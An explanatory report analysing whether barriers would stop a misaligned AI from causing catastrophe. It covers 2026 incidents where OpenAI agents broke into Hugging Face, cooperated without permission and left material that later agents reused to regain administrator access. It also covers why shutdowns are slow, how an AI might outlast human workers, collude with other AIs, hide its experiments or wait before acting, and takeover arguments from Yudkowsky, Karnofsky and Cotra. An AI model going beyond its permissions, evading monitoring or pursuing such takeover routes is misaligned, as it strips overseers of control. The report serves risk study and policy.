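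Knowing the answer helped the players less than one might expect. They wanted to shut down the affected machines but had no list of them, no way to shut down only the dangerous ones, and little idea how a shutdown would affect the public. Private companies owned most of the systems, and some of the manufacturers were abroad. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and computer networks it would need to coordinate a response. Players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage.

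That last judgement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scenario had already given the AI most of what it needed. Smith and colleagues told the players that the agents had spread everywhere, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. The players had also done no preparation and talked for two hours, so their discussion doesn't show what a government would manage with its whole staff at work. The difficulties are more informative than the players' pessimism because they arise from present facts, such as who owns the machines and who keeps a list of them, and would exist in a much milder crisis.

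The real attack of July 2026 supports the emphasis on attribution. RAND's scenario allowed a week to identify the attacker, but it took nine days from the start of the break-in, even though Hugging Face and OpenAI were cooperating and sharing evidence, and OpenAI owned the attacker. If the evidence had pointed to a foreign government's computers, or if OpenAI had been slower to admit its part, Hugging Face might still not have known in August who was responsible.

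### Why one off switch may not be enough

OpenAI owned the models that attacked Hugging Face and ran them on computers under its control, so the conditions for shutting them down were close to ideal. It stopped the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of models, and on 25 July the company stopped running the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July it was still shutting down another version from that family, which had gone unnoticed because it was little used. The process took nine days, although nothing suggests that the models resisted.

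A second problem is that an AI's work can outlast it. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents built on a different OpenAI model came across material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the same service. Shutting down all the earlier agents would not have prevented this, because the files would still have been there.

Stopping a program quickly becomes harder as the number of copies grows. If defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each of 100 independent copies, they have only a 37 per cent chance of stopping them all (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and one surviving copy might be able to restart the others. When the copies belong to different owners in different countries, each owner also has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the shutdown is not complete until the slowest owner has done so. A company's off switch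 for its own system cannot stop a model that other people are running on their own machines.

Some processes would continue even if people shut down every computer running the AI that started them. Examples include a missile in flight, a spreading disease, and a war that two governments already believe has begun.

Shutdown is still useful. It worked in July, though slowly, and each copy defenders stop leaves the rest with less computing power. A physical plot is also easier to interrupt than a digital one, since the police can close a laboratory without finding every copy of the program that designed the plot. But shutdown is the last of the four steps, and it works best early, while the process is still running in a few places that somebody controls.

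### A useful warning, or proof that notice comes late?

One hopeful reading of the 2026 incidents is that they were the sort of early failure that makes a technology safer, as plane crashes did for flying. The damage was limited, and the companies published detailed accounts and changed how they monitor their models. OpenAI also would not have found the Medicare breach when it did without the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to go further by logging such incidents systematically and having independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

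A more pessimistic reading is that preparations might not be noticed in time. OpenAI is one of the best-equipped AI companies and was monitoring its own models on its own computers, yet it learned about the attack after the victim did. Forlini argues that if the company didn't know what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them responsibly is in doubt. The agents hardly hid and left signs for weeks, but a cleverer AI might leave none.

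Sienicki and Sienicki have a framework that helps to separate the two. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither capability nor control has an agreed unit, and that a widening gap between them does not by itself mean that control has failed. The hopeful reading is that control is catching up because of the incidents, and the gloomy one is that capability is growing faster. Without agreed units, nobody can settle this by subtracting one from the other. But people can measure one component of control, delay, in days, and steadily shorter delays over a run of incidents would be evidence for the hopeful reading.

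So far there is only a hint of that. OpenAI let the test run on after the alert of 27 June, but stopped the tests within about a day of the alert of 19 July. By then, though, its staff had read about the attack on Hugging Face and had a reason to take alerts seriously. For fast digital action, the gloomier reading fits the evidence of 2026 better, mainly because the longest delays came from people who had the information but did not look at it or act on it, which better sensors would not have fixed. The incidents provide little evidence either way about slow physical preparation, where defenders have months to recover if they make the same mistakes.

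Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one. Such a law could have shortened the delay between August, when OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach, and 10 September, when it told the government. It would not have helped in the six weeks or more before OpenAI learned of the breach, because nobody knew about it.

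## Could an AI keep running after the collapse it caused?

An AI would stop running once enough people stopped working, even if nobody managed to shut it down. AI runs in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, all of which depend on human labour. RAND's fourth requirement for extinction, that the AI survive without human maintainers, follows from this dependence. Some writers argue that the same dependence also gives an AI a reason not to attack.

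An essay published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI may lead, makes this case against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI will destroy humanity. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as if everybody on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". According to the essay, both sides can lose a conflict. If everybody died tomorrow, the AI would soon stop running too, so an AI with long-term goals would be foolish to kill us before it could replace us.

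### A data centre after its workers have gone

Suppose everybody does die at once, and a 500-megawatt data centre is still running. Electricity would be the first problem. Texas alone employed 50,800 people to generate, transmit and distribute it in November 2025, according to *All Employees*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. For the whole United States, FRED's *Hours Worked for Utilities* records 852.6 million hours of such work in 2025, or about 426,000 people working 2,000 hours each.

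Some of these people make decisions that automatic controls do not. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators cut power to millions of customers to save the grid, which they later said had been less than five minutes from a complete blackout. Power stations also need fuel deliveries and repairs. Nobody has tested how long an unattended grid would last, but much of it would probably fail within days.

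The data centre would then switch to its diesel generators. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*, from a company that sells a rival to diesel backup, says that most data centres store enough for about 48 hours. The generator maker Cummins recommends at least 12, according to TechTarget. If a site holds *V* gallons, and its generators burn *g* gallons an hour for each megawatt of a load of *L* megawatts, the fuel lasts

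*t* = *V* / (*g* × *L*)

hours. With Enchanted Rock's figures of 1.75 million gallons and 73 gallons, a 500-megawatt site runs out after two days.

That assumes the AI leaves everything switched on. If it cut the load to 5 megawatts, the same fuel would last about 200 days, as long as the generators kept working and the diesel did not spoil. One reader complained that the AI Impacts essay omits obvious partial solutions because the problem is never considered from the AI's side. Rationing power seems to be one of those solutions.

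Some new sites will not need the grid. Chip.pl's *Coś coraz dziwniejszego dzieje się z infrastrukturą AI* (2026) describes a contract for 1.25 gigawatts of generators and batteries for AI data centres in Texas, which lets the owners avoid waiting for a grid connection. Another company sells a gas-burning module that uses its own waste heat for cooling and, the company says, needs no mains water. But these sites have mostly replaced dependence on the grid with dependence on the workers who supply the gas and the mechanics who service the engines.

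Chips would fail more slowly than the power supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faults in the GPUs or their memory caused about half of the stoppages, a rate of roughly 9 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that software handled nearly all the interruptions with little human help. Even if every fault destroyed a GPU, about 62 per cent would still work after five years (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62), and an AI that used only a hundredth of them would have plenty of spares.

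An AI operating at a much smaller scale might therefore keep running for months after its workers died, or longer where the power stayed on. Whether that would help it depends on what it could build in that time, and on who or what would do the physical work.

### Replacing the people who make chips

AI Impacts gives a GPU's lifetime as five to seven years. To make new GPUs, an AI would have to do the work of an industry in which a few companies dominate each step. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Much of the memory comes from South Korea, and many of the specialised chemicals come from Japan. Production across these six countries also depends on mines, shipping and ASML's roughly 5,000 suppliers.

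Much of the chip industry's knowledge exists only in the heads of its engineers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everybody in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Nuclear and biological weapons programmes also depended on tacit knowledge, but in chipmaking the need for it would protect people from an AI.

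Cotra argues that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. The first argument seems stronger because it relies on ordinary commercial motives. But it applies better to the lucrative work in a chip factory than to making the thousands of cheap parts and materials that the factory buys. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to make those, so her case depends heavily on how good robots become.

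According to an AI Impacts essay, an AI would also have to practise before it attacked, or it would be staking its whole future on untested skills. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI practising chip-making or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.

People would notice an AI's preparations to run without them, but they might well be pleased. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers Being Weak Job Creators* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Meta is reportedly testing robotic arms for maintenance in its data centres, and it discusses the effect on jobs rather than the risk of a takeover. An AI that wanted to become independent would only have to be useful, because if companies automate their factories to save money, they will carry out the tests it needs in public and at their own expense.

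### Who has a reason to hold back?

The argument from dependence applies to an AI that wants to survive and understands what it needs, but not to a human attacker.

Some AIs might not care whether they survive. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, and an AI with that kind of goal has no reason to care whether there is still electricity next year. AI Impacts accepts that its argument fails for an AI without long-term goals, but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize power or kill everyone. That reply is fair for deliberate extinction, but less reassuring about an AI that does enormous damage as a side effect of a short task. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity as the bleakest of the cases it analyses.

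An AI could also want to survive but miscalculate. It might overestimate what its robots can do, or start a war that it expected to stay small.

An AI's dependence on human-run infrastructure also doesn't protect people against harm short of collapse. Data centres stayed open throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator housed 37 staff at its control centres to keep them running if the virus spread. A society that loses one person in a hundred can usually keep its power stations working, so an AI could cause deaths on that scale without endangering itself.

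An AI's dependence on people may still protect the last survivors, even if the AI doesn't understand that it needs them. The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines could not exist without us. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines his idea with a model in which AI systems compete to reproduce and rely on people to restore them after failures. If the systems cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population also weakens the AI, which then does less harm, and the number of people never falls to zero. This requires no foresight from the AI. But the protection disappears as AI becomes able to recover on its own. The model also concerns populations that change over many generations, and it offers little reassurance about a disease that keeps spreading after the computers have stopped.

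### Waiting, or taking charge

An AI that understood that it still needed people could keep its aim and wait. In the meantime, it would have every reason to behave well and help people build robots and power stations. Years of good behaviour during that time would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

An AI could also take control first and keep people at work. AI Impacts concedes that an AI might enslave or persuade the people with the necessary skills, but thinks getting all of them to cooperate, across so many countries, would be much harder than winning over a chosen few. Cotra finds it plausible that AI could rule the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Lee is far more sceptical about robots. He thinks that a decade or more before they could replace people, an AI could in theory run a society of people who wore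 cameras and took instructions through earpieces, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

Being needed doesn't guarantee being treated well, as the history of slavery shows. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the point mathematically by treating the relationship as a bargain over resources. Let *θ* be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and *x* the share of all resources that would both keep people working and leave them as well off as they were before AI. If the AI cares nothing for people and they cannot harm it, a deal that leaves both sides better off is possible only if

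*θ* < 1 − *x*

Suppose that people need 30 per cent of the resources. An AI that would keep 60 per cent of its productivity without them loses 40 per cent if they leave, so it does better by giving them the 30 per cent. An AI that would keep 80 per cent loses only 20, which is less than people need, so no deal would benefit both sides. Even when a deal is possible, an AI in a strong bargaining position may offer little more than it takes to keep people working.

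Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Another result depends less on that assumption. If an AI can buy the same help from several groups, they will undercut one another, so only people who control something it cannot get elsewhere have leverage. The company that makes the lithography machines would have it, but an electrician probably would not, even though the data centre also needs electricians.

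People can credibly threaten to withhold labour from an AI only if they can manage without it. Otherwise, a strike might hurt them before it hurts the AI. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, staff who keep the old skills, and tested procedures for returning work to people.

Governments could lose interest in people for a similar reason. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve their citizens largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over those roles, states would have less reason to serve their citizens, even if no AI had ever sought power.

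### When could AI do without people?

Cotra (2026) proposes a strict test in *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. An AI population is self-sufficient if, after every human died, it could use its robots, mines and factories to keep making more copies of itself indefinitely. She says AIs might pass this test within five years and are more likely than not to pass it within ten. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

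Cotra's forecast starts with AI research. A later Planned Obsolescence post divides automation into three stages. At "adequacy", machines can just about make progress in a field without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the field more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without people. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AI would learn physical skills quickly, and that self-sufficiency would then mainly require installing it and building enough robots.

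This assumes that robots are held back mostly by poor software. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too, especially their hands and how often the robots break down. Starship's delivery robots seemed to work well six years before the debate, and they are still not everywhere. Self-driving cars took years to get from handling 99 per cent of situations to handling nearly all of them.

A rough calculation suggests that durability may matter more than the speed of production. If shipments of humanoid robots doubled every year from about 13,000 in 2025, the total shipped would pass 6 million in 2033 and 100 million in 2037, not far outside Cotra's ten years. But the number in use also depends on how long each robot lasts. Keeping 10 million at work takes a million new robots a year if they last ten years, and 520 million a year if they last a week. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale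 Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) notes that robots, unlike software, are physical objects, so even a sudden leap in their abilities would leave factories with an enormous amount to build.

Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might do without ordinary robots by directing laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely, but nobody has built anything close to such machines, and Lee suspects that building them could take decades.

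So far, the AI industry's need for workers has been growing. Hours worked in US electric power rose by 9 per cent between 2021 and 2025. NOTUS's *Energy Jobs Fell in Almost Every Sector Last Year* reports that transmission, distribution and storage was the only part of the energy industry to add jobs in 2025, partly because of data centres. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes skilled labour, along with chips and power, as a limit on AI's expansion. This doesn't refute Cotra, because an industry can hire more people while needing fewer per computer. But it suggests that full self-sufficiency within ten years would require a sharp reversal in the demand for workers.

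An AI could become dangerous well before it passes Cotra's test, which requires growth without end. To outlast a weakened humanity, it might need only to keep a few machines going for some years. It might also keep a small human workforce. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI might need to coerce or recruit only a small group. To get from 20 million to 1,000 in ten years, the number would have to halve about every eight months. Mohseni wants people to monitor how much AI depends on human labour, as well as how capable it is. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and work out how many people it could lose before the AIs' operation suffered.

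## Would the barriers hold against an AI far more capable than people?

Nearly all the evidence about the barriers comes from human attackers, or from AI that is still worse than a skilled person at much of the work an attack would need. Developers are trying to build AI that does all of this work better than any person. Some researchers think evidence from weaker systems would then be of very little use.

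### An opponent whose moves nobody can list

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the best-known version of this view in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he published in June 2022. Most of it explains why he expects people to fail at giving an AI safe goals. The part that concerns barriers runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI much more capable than people will consider options that never occur to them.
2. People cannot check its plans by reading them, because the plans will rely on facts about the world that people do not know.
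3. So people cannot list all the routes to catastrophe, and blocking the routes on their list leaves the rest open.
4. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody learns from a failure that kills everyone.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air came out cold, because nobody yet knew the physics.

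He also gives one concrete route to extinction, but it depends on a technology that nobody has built or shown to be possible, let alone shown that an AI could make it work at the first attempt. He presents this route only as a minimum and would expect a capable AI to find a better one, so his argument is almost impossible to refute and readers can check little of it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

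The third step is correct, and the Existential Risk Observatory made a similar complaint about RAND's three scenarios. But it doesn't follow that an open route exists. Yudkowsky accepts that intelligence doesn't always win. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at noughts and crosses, where a careful player can always force a draw. He expects people to lose in complicated domains that they understand poorly, and his main example is the human mind.

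By that standard, his argument applies to some barriers much more than others. Physicists understand very well why a nuclear bomb needs fissile material, and no computer runs without electricity, however capable its software. People understand much less about why a guard trusts a stranger or an official dismisses a warning. Human cooperation and detection are therefore the barriers most likely to fail in ways nobody predicted.

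However, the physical barriers are only as reliable as the people who look after them. An AI would be no better than a person at guessing a random six-digit code, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right, but it might persuade somebody to read out the code.

### Three hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, starts from the fact that developing a model takes far more computing power than running it. Let *C* be the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, and *r* the number per second needed to run one copy. The computers that trained the model could then run copies for a combined time of

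*C* / *r* = 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 300 million years, so the developer could run 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky assumes each copy could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He points out that 300 million is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

He took the two inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, with some adjustments. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is a tenth of her central estimate, and using hers would reduce the total to about 30 million. But he also assumed that human-level AI would arrive fairly early, around 2036. He says that her central assumptions taken together would give more copies, because training a model that needs more computing power would leave more available to run copies of it.

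The assumption that each copy is equivalent to a person is more doubtful than the arithmetic, because OpenAI's agents still cannot complete most of the company's longer research tasks without help. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so 300 million copies would together contain much less knowledge than 300 million people have.

Karnofsky's argument also depends on three conditions that the calculation doesn't establish. The copies must work together against people, find somewhere to run where people can't switch them off, and turn their numbers into physical power. He openly assumes the first. As for the other two, he expects companies to use huge numbers of AIs throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving them control of robots and weapons. He thinks the AIs could also recruit human allies to own property for them.

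The commercial part of this story is convincing for the same reason that businesses may hand over control of their warehouses. The recruiting is much less convincing, because the evidence that AI can persuade people is limited to small donations and changes of opinion that mostly faded within months.

By "defeat", Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument is as much about loss of control as about extinction. It also implies that caution by developers might not be enough. Even if they ran only a few human-level AIs, a great deal of computing power would still be used for other things, and an AI that escaped might be able to rent or steal enough of it to make copies of itself.

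### How long would the experiments take?

*Contra EY* (2022), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong a week after Yudkowsky's essay, challenges his assumption that an AI could get a new technology right without trial and error. It points out that famously fast projects, such as an American fighter aircraft that took 143 days in the 1940s, built on decades of earlier work. New kinds of technology took much longer. The Wright brothers needed four years to build an aeroplane that flew, and mass production took another 23. Messenger RNA vaccines took 36 years to go from first synthesis to mass manufacture. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labour.

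This estimate is weaker than the objection behind it. The essay measures the time between two dates, including years when hardly anyone was working on the problem. It gives 40 years for the atomic bomb by counting from Einstein's theory of relativity. But the bomb was made possible by the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first one exploded less than seven years later. Readers also objected that an AI would start with everything people have already learned. One of them promised to explain in detail how an AI could do it in under a year, but apparently left the site without posting the explanation.

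Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection on their book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. A shopping trip with two hours of riding on horseback and one hour of shopping would take 72 minutes with a car ten times faster than the horse, because the shopping would still take an hour.

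To put this more generally, suppose a project takes people *T* years and they spend a share *w* of that time on experiments. If an AI thinks *k* times faster and cuts the time spent on experiments by a factor of *m*, the project takes

*t* = *T* × ((1 − *w*)/*k* + *w*/*m*)

For a 30-year project that is half experiments, and an AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than people, the results are:

| Reduction in experiment time (*m*) | Length of project |
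|---|---|
| None | 15 years |
| 5 times | 3 years |
| 15 times | 1 year |
| 100 times | 8 weeks |

So thinking faster soon stops helping, and the disagreement is about how large *m* is. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be large, because an AI could find answers in data that people had already collected, run many rough tests in parallel instead of one slow one, or build a device that would work whichever theory was true.

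One of their examples is the Human Genome Project, which used better methods to map most of the genome in its last two years and finished two years early. That is good evidence that researchers can reduce a bottleneck. But the project took 13 years, and the better methods needed machines that people had to build and test.

They also cite Einstein, whose general theory of relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit before anyone tested it on new data. They count eight years from the theory to the test, at the eclipse of 1919, and say the wait held up no real progress. In 1911, however, Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected the figure in 1915 through further reasoning, which supports their point, but one of the best reasoners alive had been wrong for four years. A planet's orbit is also among the simplest systems in nature, far simpler than a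 living cell.

Some physical processes take time no matter who runs them. According to a comment reproduced in *Contra EY*, a chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to go from raw material to finished product, even in a factory with all the right machines. An AI might redesign the process, but it would then have to wait for people to build the new machines.

Experiments cause delays even when all the work happens inside a computer. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on how much AI could speed up their field. One said there was already a backlog.

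The trial-and-error objection is therefore good evidence against a sudden catastrophe that relies on new technology, but much weaker evidence of long-term safety. *Contra EY* itself predicts that Yudkowsky will eventually be right, after an AI has spent decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains. The objection also gives little reassurance about dangers that need no invention, such as a false warning that provokes a nuclear war.

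### What can simulation replace?

An AI could avoid many experiments if it could simulate them accurately enough. The basic laws that govern ordinary matter are already known, but they are hard to apply. A computer would have to store 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, to describe exactly the 28 electrons in one sodium and one chlorine atom, even if each electron had only ten possible positions along each of the three dimensions.

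Physicists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones take more computation. The work grows with the cube of the number of electrons in one common method, and with the fourth power in a more accurate one. Suppose the first method takes 1 minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes.

| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
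| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A thousand times more computing power would cut the last figure to 19 years. Even the more accurate method is often wrong by several per cent. An AI might discover much better approximations, but there is a mathematical limit to how good a fast approximation can be, and nobody knows what that limit is for most problems.

Learning from data can sometimes replace the calculation. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, without solving the exact equations. It still depended on experiments, because it had learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. *Contra EY* emphasised that AlphaFold 2 could not handle proteins bound to other molecules. Two years later, AlphaFold 3 could predict many of those structures, so it's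 risky to assume that the current limits of such software will last.

Even a perfect simulation would need the right starting information. An AI could know all of physics and still not know which impurities were in a particular tank, or which employee would come back early from lunch.

How well simulation works also affects the chance of detection. If each physical experiment has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, and the risks are independent, the chance of staying hidden is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of experiments. This is about 90 per cent for 10 experiments but less than 1 per cent for 500. An AI that could simulate nearly everything would need so few experiments that its plot might well stay secret.

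In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky similarly argues that an AI working on people's behalf could not fail a thousand times at something drastic, because people would notice. For the same reason, a hostile AI would also need to succeed within its first few attempts. But this applies only to tests that look suspicious, and companies would willingly run experiments that promised better factories or medicines.

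### Would the AIs stick together?

If many AIs existed, people might be safer because the AIs could check one another. AIs whose goals conflict with ours probably have goals that conflict with each other's, so people could reward them for reporting plots. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this reasoning but argues for the opposite conclusion, that such AIs would ally against people.

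Yudkowsky thinks that having AIs oversee each other would fail once they were capable enough. He argues that they could inspect one another's code and verify promises in a way that people can't, so twenty superintelligences with different aims would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. On their book's website, he and Soares compare the arrangement to a few children who govern a city of sociopaths by paying informers from a treasure chest, which works until the sociopaths realise they can take the chest (*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*).

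The analogy fits AIs that could already win. Before that point, each AI has to decide whether the others will join in. Suppose 20 AIs know of a plot and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent is only about 12 per cent (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). But copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so 20 copies might be almost as likely as one to keep the secret. This helps Karnofsky's argument, which begins with copies of a single model.

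Inspecting code is also harder than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, at least for today's AI. A large model consists of billions of numbers that even its makers mostly can't interpret, and companies guard those numbers closely. An AI would need access to a rival's numbers and a way to understand them before it could rely on the rival's promises.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without permission, but they ran on closely related models from one company and had similar tasks, so their interests barely conflicted. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether AIs with opposed goals would cooperate. Conflict between AIs would not necessarily protect people either, because people could die in a war between machines just as civilians die in wars between states.

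### Fighting or settling

AIs and people with conflicting goals would not have to fight. Most disputes between states end without war, because war destroys some of what both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model of such disputes to AIs about as powerful as humanity.

If AIs and people fight over resources worth 1, the winner takes what is left after a share *d* is destroyed. If the AIs' chance of winning is *p*, they gain from a settlement that gives them more than *p*(1 − *d*), and people gain from one that leaves them more than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). With even chances and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side would get 0.4 on average by fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4.

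If the two sides disagree about who would win, they may not find such a division. Suppose that the AIs put their chance at 70 per cent and people put it at 30. Each side then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and together they want 1.12 when there is only 1 to share. In general, a deal is possible only if the AIs' estimate of their own chance exceeds people's estimate of it by no more than

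*d* / (1 − *d*)

Here that is 25 percentage points. Goldstein thinks a larger disagreement is quite likely, because there has never been a war between people and an AI to learn from, test scores do not translate into odds of victory, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI could win.

A change in the balance of power can cause war even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with resources worth 1. The winner of a war in the first period keeps the resources of both, but war destroys a fifth of their value. People have a 70 per cent chance of winning now, but will have only a 10 per cent chance later. If they fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12. If they wait, they could expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from a war in the second period, so the AIs would have no reason to offer them much more than that. Even if the AIs gave up everything in the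 first period, people would end up with only about 1.08. People would therefore do better to attack now, and the AIs, knowing this, might strike first.

An off switch makes this worse, because agreeing to one would weaken the AI. Wars between people also often stay limited because each side has similar things the other can spare, such as cities or civilians. Goldstein notes that AIs might have neither, and that their data centres may be inside human cities.

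He suggests measuring AI capabilities better, slowing their growth, and giving AIs property rights or even their own territory, so that they would have more to lose from war. The first two proposals fit well with keeping the barriers strong, but giving AIs property or territory would partly remove those barriers, since an AI with land and money would already have much of what it would otherwise have to steal.

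The model isn't useful for analyzing an AI dramatically stronger than people. Goldstein compares that case to people who step on anthills. As *p* approaches 1, the smallest share that people would accept instead of war approaches zero, so a deal might still be possible, but it would leave them almost nothing. His analysis is therefore more relevant to Karnofsky's human-level copies than to Yudkowsky's superintelligence.

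### Who has to prove what?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that AI will quickly become far more capable than people. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that the leading philosophical defences of runaway self-improvement rely on claims about growth that they do not adequately support. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper cites the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

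One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. For example, according to research that *Contra EY* cites, keeping the density of computer chips growing at a constant rate took 18 times as much research effort in the 2010s as in 1971.

More effort can make up for this, as it did for chips. UNESCO counted roughly nine million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be more than 30 times as many. But they would have to share the same laboratories and computers, so progress would probably speed up by much less than 30 times. Thorstad's criticism is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence, but it barely weakens Karnofsky's argument, which only requires AIs to match people.

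It is also debatable whether further acceleration or steady growth is the more extraordinary claim. The world economy grew faster and faster over most of recorded history, so someone who takes the long view might find further acceleration unsurprising, while someone who looks only at the last fifty years would expect steady growth.

The burden of proof is hardest to assign when nobody can name a way past the barriers. Clever people have sometimes missed a way that existed. In 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Greater intelligence doesn't help when the laws of physics rule something out, as they do a perpetual motion machine, but few of the barriers to catastrophe are that firm. Most depend on institutions and habits, so it would be rash to assume that no unknown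 way past them exists.

The possibility that such an AI would find a route unknown to people is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify the near-certainty expressed in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. An unknown route might exist but be too slow or too easy to notice. A December 2025 review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls their central claim unproven, partly because they do not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed.

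Developers who say their AI will be safe also have a burden of proof. An aircraft maker has to show that a new plane is safe before it carries passengers, and the passengers don't have to identify the part that will fail. There are good reasons to apply the same rule to AI that might be able to kill millions of people. But a regulator can demand proof of safety without thinking that disaster is likely, so the rule is not evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast.

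## How do researchers turn barriers into probabilities?

A regulator who demands proof that an AI is safe has to decide how much risk to accept, so someone has to quantify the risk. The natural method is to list the barriers, estimate the probability of getting past each one, and multiply the probabilities. Researchers used this method for nuclear terrorism long before anyone used it for AI, and two of them produced estimates that differed by a factor of at least 50,000.

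### Twenty tasks or three stages

In *The Atomic Terrorist?*, part of his book *Atomic Obsession* (2010), Mueller divides building and detonating a nuclear bomb into 20 tasks, all of which a terrorist group would have to complete. If the group had an even chance at each task, which he considers absurdly generous, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. If it had one chance in three at each task, which he thinks somewhat more realistic, it would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

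Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, starts with the groups. He supposes that two groups in the world are capable of trying, and that each has a 30 per cent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. An attempt then has three stages. The group must obtain a weapon or the material for one (a 20 per cent chance, averaged over four ways of doing it), make a bomb that works (40 per cent), and deliver it and set it off (70 per cent). One attempt therefore succeeds with probability

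0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

With six attempts expected over ten years, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.056)⁶ ≈ 0.29

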